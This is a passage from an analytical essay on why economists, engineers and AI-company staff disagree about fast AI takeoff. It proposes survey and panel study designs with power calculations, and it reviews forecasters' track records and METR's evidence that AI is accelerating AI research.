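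The date of a survey can matter even more. The thirteen-year shift in AI researchers' forecast for HLMI took fourteen months, whereas the forecast had changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022. A comparison of engineers surveyed in 2022 with economists surveyed in 2023 could have shown a large difference between the professions that was really caused by the survey dates. Even within a single study, if the shift was steady, a group that answered four months after another would have predicted HLMI almost four years sooner.

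Answers about takeoff were far more stable. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues repeated three questions about an intelligence explosion from the 2016 survey. The only median that changed after 2016 was the estimated chance that machines would be vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI, which rose from 50% to 60%. But the last of these surveys was in 2023, before AI systems were doing a substantial share of AI research, and opinions may have become less stable since.

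A question with a deadline can also make a disagreement about timing look like a disagreement about takeoff. Suppose engineers expect AI to take over AI research in 2030 and economists expect it in 2036, but both think superhuman AI will follow within two years. Asked whether superhuman AI will exist by 2034, the engineers say yes and the economists say no. The economists look sceptical about takeoff, although they agree with the engineers about it. People also confuse the two questions in conversation. The professor who told Field and colleagues that people in China think an intelligence explosion is impossible went on to say that "they think it's years ahead", which is a view about when it will happen.

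Company staff may also see progress earlier, because they use new models before anyone else can. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies keep these models private, outsiders will have to judge the speed of progress from older systems. Academics might then reach company staff's current views a year or two later, and a single survey would not show whether the gap was a delay or a lasting disagreement.

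## Study designs that could tell the explanations apart

Surveying the same people again a year or two later would show whether academics had come to agree with company staff or still disagreed. A single larger survey is cheaper and worth doing first, since it can at least rule out chance.

### A larger survey

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a link of a given strength if it exists. To detect a correlation r at the usual 5% significance threshold, they need roughly (2.80 ÷ artanh r)² + 3 people, where artanh r, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, is close to r when r is small.

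| True correlation | People needed |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29 |
| −0.3 | 85 |
| −0.2 | 194 |
| −0.12 | 543 |

The last row shows the link between experience and belief that remained after adjusting for age in the invented example above. With sixteen clear cases, Tomasik had only about a 20% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3. Karger and colleagues' sample of 69 economists and 52 AI experts would give about a 92% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3, but only a 60% chance of detecting one of −0.2.

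These figures hold only if respondents are independent. If a fifth of the variation in opinion lies between employers, and everyone at an employer has the same kind of background, a survey with 20 people from each employer needs 408 people instead of 85. Recruiting five from each reduces that to 153. Recruiting a few people from many employers is therefore better, but there are too few frontier companies to do this with them.

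Testing many measures of background makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher tests ten unrelated variables at the 5% level and none has a real link with belief, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Six measures of background and six questions about belief make 36 possible tests, which would raise the chance to 84% if the tests were independent. Overlapping variables, such as age and experience, lower these figures somewhat. The researcher could use a stricter 0.5% level for each of ten tests, but detecting a correlation of −0.3 would then take 142 people instead of 85. Preregistering the study would avoid the need for a larger sample. This means publicly naming one measure of belief and one of background before collecting data.

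Researchers should choose their measure of professional background before they see any forecasts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) quotes a reader called Jim, who asked whether he had "a real job where you use this stuff". Patel replied that he uses AI every day, but that whether he has a real job is debatable. He would count as experienced if a study measured daily AI use, but as an outsider if it measured software careers. Researchers who chose between these measures after seeing his forecast could count him as evidence for either side.

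Correlated causes are hard to separate, even with a large preregistered survey. If age and experience correlate at 0.8, estimating the effect of experience as precisely as if they were uncorrelated takes about 2.8 times as many people, or roughly 240 instead of 85. Recruiting older people who are new to software and younger people with long careers would reduce that number. But no increase in sample size would show whether people changed their minds at work or chose the work because of what they believed.

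### Following people through career changes

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that people with long experience of AI research were the best judges of how close human-level AI was. He would have been very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience who thought it was nearly here. By 2025, most of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. Experienced researchers may have changed their minds, or people with different views may have entered the field. A panel study, which puts the same questions to the same people every year, could distinguish between these two explanations.

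The economist Charles Jones would be a good person to include. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will slow its effect on growth, as the weakest link limits a chain. He thinks growth could still exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all of those tasks. Anthropic approached him about a job when the article was already in proof, and he took leave from Stanford to work at the company from 30 June 2026. The article therefore records what he thought before the company could have influenced him. But if by 2027 he expects faster growth, the reason could be his new colleagues or the progress of AI. Anthropic may also have approached him partly because of his views.

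A comparison group helps with the first of these problems. Suppose economists who join AI companies raise their estimated chance of a takeoff lasting under a year from 15% to 35%, while similar economists who stay at universities raise theirs from 10% to 22%. The movers' estimate rose by 20 points and the others' by 12, so the move accounts for about 8 points. The other 5 points of the final 13-point gap existed before anyone moved, which is the selection effect. Without the comparison group, researchers would attribute all 20 points to the job.

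News can easily produce a shared rise like this. In November 2026, Mowshowitz described many people reconsidering their timelines after a single METR report. Someone who joined an AI company that month and became more confident might have become more confident without joining.

The calculation also assumes that the movers' views would have changed as much as everyone else's if they had stayed. This is false if people tend to move when they are already starting to agree with a company's view. Several surveys before the move would show this trend. People who lose interest in AI may also stop answering, which would make the panel look increasingly convinced.

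A panel needs fewer people in each comparison group than a one-off survey, because each person serves as their own baseline. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 35 points, as they did for Müller and Bostrom's 30-year question, and a person's answers in different years correlate at 0.8. Detecting an effect of 10 points then takes about 77 people who change jobs and 77 who don't, while a one-off survey would need 193 in each group. People who change jobs are hard to find, however. If 2% of a panel did so each year, it would take 770 people to produce 77 job changers in five years, so researchers should recruit heavily among people who are about to change jobs, such as doctoral students in their last year.

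### What people on the 2014 graph said later

Tomasik's graph can serve as a rough first round of a panel. The table follows six of the people on it.

| Person | Position in 2014 | Later statements | Work since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Unsure | "Gentle" singularity (2025); "in the singularity" (2026) | Co-founded and runs OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Soft | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year (2026) | OpenAI, research institute, US government, OpenAI board |
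| Robin Hanson | Soft | Foom is possible but overestimated (2019) | Economics professor throughout |
| Elon Musk | Hard, by inference | A hard takeoff is under way (2026) | Co-founded OpenAI, founded xAI |
| Max Tegmark | Hard | Superintelligence would be a new species (2026) | Physics professor throughout |
| Brian Tomasik | Soft | Not established | Research on reducing suffering |

Christiano's view seems to have changed the most. Reducing Suffering quotes his early view that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments" were very unlikely to bring AI to superhuman levels. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the first six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul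 Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

These statements do not strictly contradict each other. His early doubt was about developments that were at once rapid, discontinuous and unanticipated, and he anticipates this one. Larsen, who thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts, cites a definition from Christiano under which a takeoff is slow if GDP doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. By that definition, the takeoff would be fast if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled GDP within a year, but it could still be slow if a shortage of factories delayed the boom.

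Paul Christiano's career does not explain the change very well. He led alignment research at OpenAI and left, yet in a later Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, his timelines were still "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The 40% appears to be the Dyson sphere forecast that Besiroglu cited, so it is not directly comparable with a forecast of superintelligence. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 because he already thought the danger was acute and hoped to reduce it.

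His risk estimates show why a panel has to repeat its exact wording. In September he put the risk over the next year at 4%. In November he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His estimate may have risen, but the November statement is also consistent with 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms.

We can't tell whether Musk's view has changed, because Tomasik was only guessing at it in 2014. TeamDay's *Elon Musk* summarises a 2026 conversation in which he said a hard takeoff was already under way and expected fully automated AI development no later than the end of 2027. He seems to mean something other than foom, because several companies, including his own, are competing in the process he describes.

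Altman's position is hard to code at any date. Fortune (2025) inferred from his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that he was in the slow, or at least "slowish", camp. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for a similar view on his behalf, but without his input, so a careful coder would leave it out. In February 2026 he described progress inside the leading companies as faster than he had anticipated (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*, 2026). By July he was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). He may not have changed his mind about the speed, since a singularity could still be gentle.

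The professors' records have gaps. Tomasik's source for Tegmark was a book that suggested a takeoff of "hours or seconds". In October 2026, InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* reported Tegmark's warning that superintelligent machines would amount to a new species able to build factories and copy itself. That could happen in a week or over a century. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that many people still overestimated the probability of foom. In the later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the economy might double every few months. Neither statement shows how Hanson reacted to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

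Naam, whom Tomasik also placed on the soft side, was still a sceptic in September 2026. But according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that an explosion is not imminent, which is partly a claim about timing.

Six people are too few to settle the question, even with perfect records. Three have worked at or led frontier companies since 2014 and three have not. Even if all of the first three had moved towards foom and none of the others had, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.10. The six are also famous, they speak to audiences that include investors and politicians, and Tomasik did not choose them at random. They are more useful for testing the coding rules before anyone spends money on a real panel.

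### Experiments on arguments, evidence and access

A new job brings new colleagues, new information and often more money, so even a good panel study may not show which of these changed someone's mind. Although researchers can't assign careers at random, they can randomly assign some of these things separately.

Exposure to arguments is the easiest factor to assign in an experiment. Field had about 22 people for each of his reading passages, enough to detect only a very large shift of about 0.84 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.3 takes about 175 people per passage. Testing whether two professions converge is harder because it requires measuring a change in the gap between them. Half of the participants from each profession would read the arguments, and the other half would read something unrelated. With the same assumptions as for the panel, detecting a 10-point fall in the gap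 would take 154 people in each of the four groups if everyone answered both before and after reading, and 385 if they answered only afterwards. Asking the questions again a month later would show whether the effect lasted or people had just been agreeing with what they had read.

Showing participants evidence may work better than showing them arguments, if they say beforehand what would change their minds. Hanson, for example, told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by cases in which one big innovation made a large difference to a system's performance, and by evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates. An experiment could show half of the participants large single innovations and the other half gradual improvement, such as that of the best locomotives, which Hanson cites. If economists and engineers react alike to the same evidence,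 the gap between their beliefs probably comes from having seen different examples.

Researchers can also assign participants the numbers to use in a model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an informal account of Davidson's model, gives his median estimate that training human-level AI would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. If he used 10³¹ instead, he would give about a 40% chance to a takeoff of under a year and 70% to one of under three years. An experimenter could tell half the participants from each profession to assume the higher number and half to assume the lower one. If economists and engineers who assume the same number still disagree, something other than that number is causing the gap.

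Structured disagreement studies take longer because they bring together people with opposing views and ask them to find the source of their dispute, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done for AI risk. They may not produce agreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that technologists and economists still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

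People who start with different beliefs can still disagree after responding to the same evidence in the same way. Suppose an engineer gives foom a 50% chance, an economist gives it 1%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if foom is coming as if it isn't. The engineer's odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%. The economist's go from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. Both multiplied their odds by ten, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to 82. Researchers who measured convergence only in percentage points would wrongly conclude that one of them had ignored the evidence. They should compare odds as well, and decide in advance how to handle answers of 0% and 100%. They should also ask participants how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if foom were coming, since people in different professions might differ in how they interpret evidence as well as in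 their starting beliefs.

The most informative experiment would probably involve unreleased AI models. A frontier company could offer early access to 77 of 154 interested academics, chosen at random, and researchers could survey all 154 before and several months after. If those with access moved towards the views of company staff, inside knowledge would explain part of the gap, because the academics would still have the same employers and no shares in the company. The company would have to let them report disappointing results freely. The volunteers might be more open to persuasion than other academics, so the result would show that access can change academics' views, but not how much it would change them across the whole profession.

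### Finding which input carries the gap

Two professions can disagree about foom because they disagree about one step in the argument. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the popular view into three claims: AI will soon improve itself, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. He points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists and AI experts disagreed mostly about the third claim.

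For takeoff, a survey could use ordinary language to ask about the inputs to Davidson and Houlden's model. It could ask how many times software efficiency would double if cumulative research effort doubled, which gives r. It could also ask how much faster progress would be with ten times as many researchers and the same computers. An answer of "twice as fast" corresponds to p = 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

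The second answer affects how people interpret current evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. If an agent's workday were as useful as a person's, total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort alone. Someone who sees no bottleneck would conclude that research is going about four times as fast, while someone who puts p at 0.3 would conclude that it is going only 1.5 times as fast.

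Suppose engineers and economists both put p at 0.3. Engineers answer that r is 2 and that software progress would be eight times its recent pace as soon as AI does all AI research, while economists answer that r is 0.5 and that progress would be twice its recent pace. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would take under each combination of these answers, starting from the recent pace of one doubling every three months.

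| | Economists' initial speed-up (2×) | Engineers' initial speed-up (8×) |
|---|---|---|
| **Economists' returns (r = 0.5)** | 3.8 years | 11 months |
| **Engineers' returns (r = 2)** | 10 months | 11 weeks |

The economists' forecast is about 18 times as long as the engineers'. The initial speed-up accounts for a factor of 4 and the returns to research for a factor of 4.6, so evidence about either could close about half the gap. With real answers, one input might account for nearly all of the gap.

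The survey should also cover the time until full automation, to separate disagreements about timelines from disagreements about takeoff. Fortune reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Christiano thinks full automation could easily take from several months to several years.

A list of inputs can leave out an important one, such as generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that most models neglect it. Growth cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation of AI needed a three-month training run, a year would contain only four generations, and each would have to be 5.6 times as good as the last for a thousandfold gain. An engineer who has waited for many training runs may be more likely to think of this delay than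 an economist working with a smooth growth equation.

People may also start with a conclusion and pick inputs to match. To check for this, a survey could ask half the respondents for their overall forecast first and the other half for the inputs first. If forecasts calculated from the inputs differ much less between professions than the stated forecasts do, the inputs don't explain the disagreement.

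### A one-page protocol

1. **People.** Recruit 310 economists, 310 university AI researchers and 310 programmers who do not work on AI, at random from staff and professional lists, with at most five from any employer. Add 40 researchers from each of the five frontier companies. Analyse these 200 separately, since they may be worth only about 23 independent respondents.
2. **Belief.** Use one main measure: the chance that AI will go from matching the best AI researchers to far surpassing people at all cognitive tasks in under a year, with every other project too far behind to catch up.
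3. **Background.** Use one main measure: the share of working time over the past five years that the person spent building or testing software for other people to use. Also record age, degree, employers, forums read and shares owned.
4. **Registration.** Publish the main hypothesis, the coding rules and the analysis before sending any invitations. Label every other comparison exploratory.
5. **Inputs.** Ask for returns to research, the effect of ten times as many researchers, the initial speed-up, generation time and the date of full automation. Put these before the main forecast for a random half of each group.
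6. **Arguments.** Give a random half of each group the best short cases for and against foom, and the other half an unrelated article. Repeat the main question straight afterwards and a month later.
7. **Access.** Ask a frontier company to give 77 of 154 academic volunteers, chosen by lot, early use of a new model.
8. **Follow-up.** Repeat the main questions every year for five years, and keep surveying people who change jobs.

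If a fifth of the variation in opinion lies between employers, the 930 people in the three main groups would be equivalent to at least 517 independent respondents. That is more than enough to detect a correlation of −0.2, and almost enough to detect it after adjusting for age, if age is as closely tied to experience as in the example above.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Future company staff already believe in foom before they move | Selection |
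| People change their answers after moving, by more than those who stay | Something about the new job, such as its work, colleagues or pay |
| The gap disappears among people of the same age | Age or generation |
| Reading the arguments narrows the gap in odds | Familiarity with the arguments |
| Academics with early access move towards company staff | Inside knowledge |
| The gap disappears among people who give the same inputs | Disagreement about how AI research works |

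## What believers' backgrounds say about whether foom is likely

Researchers could find a strong link between people's work and their views on takeoff and still not know who is right. People who bring up engineers' doubts usually want to go further and conclude that foom is improbable. Their argument needs four premises:

1. People with more experience of building software are more likely to doubt foom.
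2. Building software teaches people something about how fast an AI could improve itself.
3. They doubt foom because of that lesson, and not because of their age, colleagues or temperament.
4. Whoever uses the argument has not already taken the lesson into account.

The last premise is easy to overlook. If someone lowers their estimate of foom after reading how often software projects run late, then lowers it again on learning that engineers have doubts for the same reason, they have counted one consideration twice. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that foom is less likely than one would otherwise think. Whether foom is "probably false" depends on how likely it seemed beforehand.

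### What building software teaches

Programmers spend years on projects that take longer than anyone planned, and some of those projects never work. They have also heard many times that a new tool would make them obsolete, but these tools let them attempt larger and more complicated systems instead. This experience gives them good reason to doubt that an AI could redesign itself in a week.

But the speed of improvement depends on how much skilled effort is available as well as on how hard the work is. Programmers learn a lot about the difficulty from their careers. Until recently they learned almost nothing about what happens when the programmer improves too, because people did the programming and their abilities hardly changed from one project to the next. In the foom scenario, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one, so a programmer could judge the difficulty correctly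 and still misjudge the speed. This objection doesn't make theorists any more reliable, since most of them have no experience of doing the work or of a programmer that improves along with it.

Yampolskiy made a harsher objection when he saw Tomasik's graph. He says on the website Reducing Suffering that being too close to something can stop people from seeing the big picture. As examples, he says that Uber drivers he asks about self-driving cars either aren't worried or don't know what he is talking about, and that rooms full of accountants stare blankly when he asks about blockchain.

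His examples are people whose work a technology might replace but who have no special knowledge of it. A driver knows about traffic and passengers but usually little about computer vision. A programmer who has never trained an AI model may be in much the same position, but an AI researcher is more like an engineer who builds self-driving cars. Insiders who aren't worried are also sometimes right. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but blockchain has so far done little to replace accountants.

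### Company staff and the argument in reverse

The same argument can support foom. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier AI companies were the most inclined to expect AI to automate AI research. If working close to a technology gives people insight, these researchers' expectations should count in favour of rapid progress. Anyone who trusts the doubtful programmers of 2014 but dismisses the company researchers of 2025 needs a reason. One possible reason is the company researchers' financial interests, but they also have more relevant experience, which is a reason to trust them more than the programmers.

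Company staff have evidence that outsiders lack. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. He also argues that outsiders had a clue all along, because people with access to the hidden data kept saying it pointed to short timelines.

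But people can misjudge even work they know well. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with and without AI tools. They thought the tools made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. That result applies to the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Measurements by company staff therefore deserve more weight than their impressions.

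### When the origin of a belief matters

Philosophers have discussed a more general version of this problem. In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) recounts how he later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. An analytic sentence, such as "Pediatricians are doctors", is true because of what its words mean (*The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). The truth of a synthetic sentence, such as "Pediatricians are rich", also depends on facts about the world.

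Both groups of students knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that going to Oxford was, in some sense, why he accepted the distinction. He found this "disturbing" because having gone there was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Other philosophers have tried to explain the worry away. Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good evidence for a belief could count the upbringing that led them to it as luck. Vavova objects that people could then ignore the discovery that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland was the capital of Maine. Roger White argued that Cohen should be troubled only by the fact that other intelligent people disagree with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same belief, they would have reason to doubt it even though nobody disagreed. Miriam Schoenfield thinks that the same evidence can rationally support more than one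 conclusion, so discovering that upbringing led someone to a belief usually doesn't undermine it. But she allows that Cohen might have reason to suspect he had broken his own standards of reasoning.

Vavova's own test is whether a person has good reason to think they are mistaken, independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it. She imagines an experiment in which participants read data and find it convincing. The experimenters then reveal that they had subliminally primed half of them to misread it. A participant can't dismiss the problem by remembering that the data looked convincing, since it would have looked convincing either way. Cohen was in a similar position, because he thought the two universities were equally good and one group of students had to be wrong. If he had known that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could have worried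 less. Vavova doesn't ask people to prove they are reliable before believing anything, because nobody could do that without assuming something.

Unlike Cohen's universities, professions give people different evidence. A programmer who doubts foom after seeing twenty years of failed projects may have learned something relevant, but one who doubts it because colleagues laugh at the idea has not. The same person could have both reasons and be unable to tell which matters more.

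Vavova's test also rules out an argument common on both sides. Believers call engineers biased for failing to grasp recursive self-improvement, and engineers call theorists biased for ignoring how hard software is. In making these accusations, each side assumes it is right about foom. A record of accurate forecasts on other questions would be a better reason to trust one group, since it doesn't depend on that assumption.

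### How far engineers' doubts should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives foom a 30% chance and then learns that most engineers reject it. If foom is false, they would expect most engineers to reject it with probability 0.9. If foom is true, the probability depends on what experience does. It is 0.5 if experience brings insight, but still 0.9 if experience only brings bias. (All of these figures are invented.)

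With equal weight on insight and bias, the probability that most engineers would reject a true forecast of foom is (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.7. The new estimate is then:

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.21 ÷ 0.84 = 25%

The table compares this with other discoveries and other views about experience. The figures for company staff mirror those for engineers. If foom is true, the probability that most staff expect it is 0.9. If foom is false, that probability is 0.5 if experience gives staff insight and 0.9 if it biases them.

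| Discovery | Experience brings insight | Equal weight on both | Experience brings only bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most engineers reject foom | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Most engineers do not reject foom | 68% | 56% | 30% |
| Most company staff expect foom | 44% | 36% | 30% |

Engineers' doubts change the estimate little because most engineers would probably doubt foom whether or not it was coming. Widespread acceptance among engineers would be more surprising, so it would change the estimate much more. The doubts alone would lower the estimate to 5% only if the chance of most engineers rejecting a true forecast of foom were about 11%. Few people who cite these doubts as evidence against foom have shown that engineers are that good at recognising it in advance.

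Someone who gives equal weight to insight and bias will return to an estimate of 30% after learning that most engineers reject foom and most company staff expect it. This assumes the two groups make their mistakes independently. Polling more people wouldn't remove a bias that a whole group shares.

### Who has forecast well

How much insight we credit to each group should depend partly on how well it has predicted AI in the past. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between current predictions and those that had already failed. Many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study compared what people predicted more than how accurate they were. It also covered only when human-level AI would arrive, not how quickly AI would improve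 after that.

Later forecasts have been easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the specialists' forecast was better, though both groups had considered the result unlikely.

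Forecasters who follow AI research closely have made mistakes in both directions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. One sign would have been AI completing software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with a success rate of about 50%, by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been only about 50% faster than the historical rate. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But in November METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

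Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also had to revise a forecast quickly. In January 2026 she predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The longest time horizon measured by then was about five hours. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the year would end above 100. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November, which makes both forecasts hard to score.

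Even forecasters known for expecting a fast takeoff underestimated the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Anthropic came closer, with an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, but METR relied on the company's data, so the comparison doesn't independently test its foresight.

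These records suggest that being close to frontier AI helped somewhat with forecasts for 2026. They cover only a few people, several of whom share ideas and models, and none of whom are philosophers or commercial programmers. They also don't test anyone's forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research completely.

### What the automation of AI research shows

According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are on the way, while others see the same trend as a mundane extension of existing tools.

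METR's investigation of Anthropic provides the most direct evidence so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

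The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI is responsible for 80% of this smaller speed-up too, it contributes a factor of about 1.4^0.8 = 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

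Even a 1.7-fold speed-up is consistent with two very different futures. If extra researchers face the diminishing returns that Davidson and Houlden assume (p = 0.3), AI must already be multiplying research effort by about six (1.7^(1/0.3) = 5.9), and the loop could grow much stronger as AI improves. But the same speed-up would occur if AI did 41% of the work instantly and people did the other 59% at their old pace (1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.7). Progress would then speed up further only if AI learned to do the work that people still do.

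That work seems to be largely judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags far behind them in choosing goals. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. These weaknesses may not last, but they limit what we can infer about full automation from a speed-up on well-defined tasks.

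An intelligence explosion should also shorten the time AI takes to double its abilities. Greenblatt puts the doubling time for time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. However, companies could also have shortened it by spending more or finding a better training method. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a steady exponential fits models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity by a fixed date. Including models from 2026 would make this comparison a more useful test.

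Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** He thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate improvement in the models recently produced a large increase in useful labour.
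- **More labour increases the total research effort.** Progress has doubled in pace without a matching acceleration in computing power. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views that he has seen economists endorse. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and some new methods may work only at larger scales.
- **More research effort produces better AI.** He raises his estimate of this step only a little. Some recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time, and not from extra effort.

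Davidson points out that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration still has to explain it. If the extra labour was small, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third step. He still thinks that an explosion "could go either way". Lifland and colleagues are more confident of one, and now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027.

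The Anthropic findings provide even less evidence about foom than about an intelligence explosion. A doubling in the pace of progress falls far short of a takeoff in days or weeks, and people still choose most of the research goals. METR also studied only one company. To learn whether a single project could leave its rivals unable to respond, investigators would have to measure the gap between several companies' unreleased models and see whether it grows as AI does more of the research.
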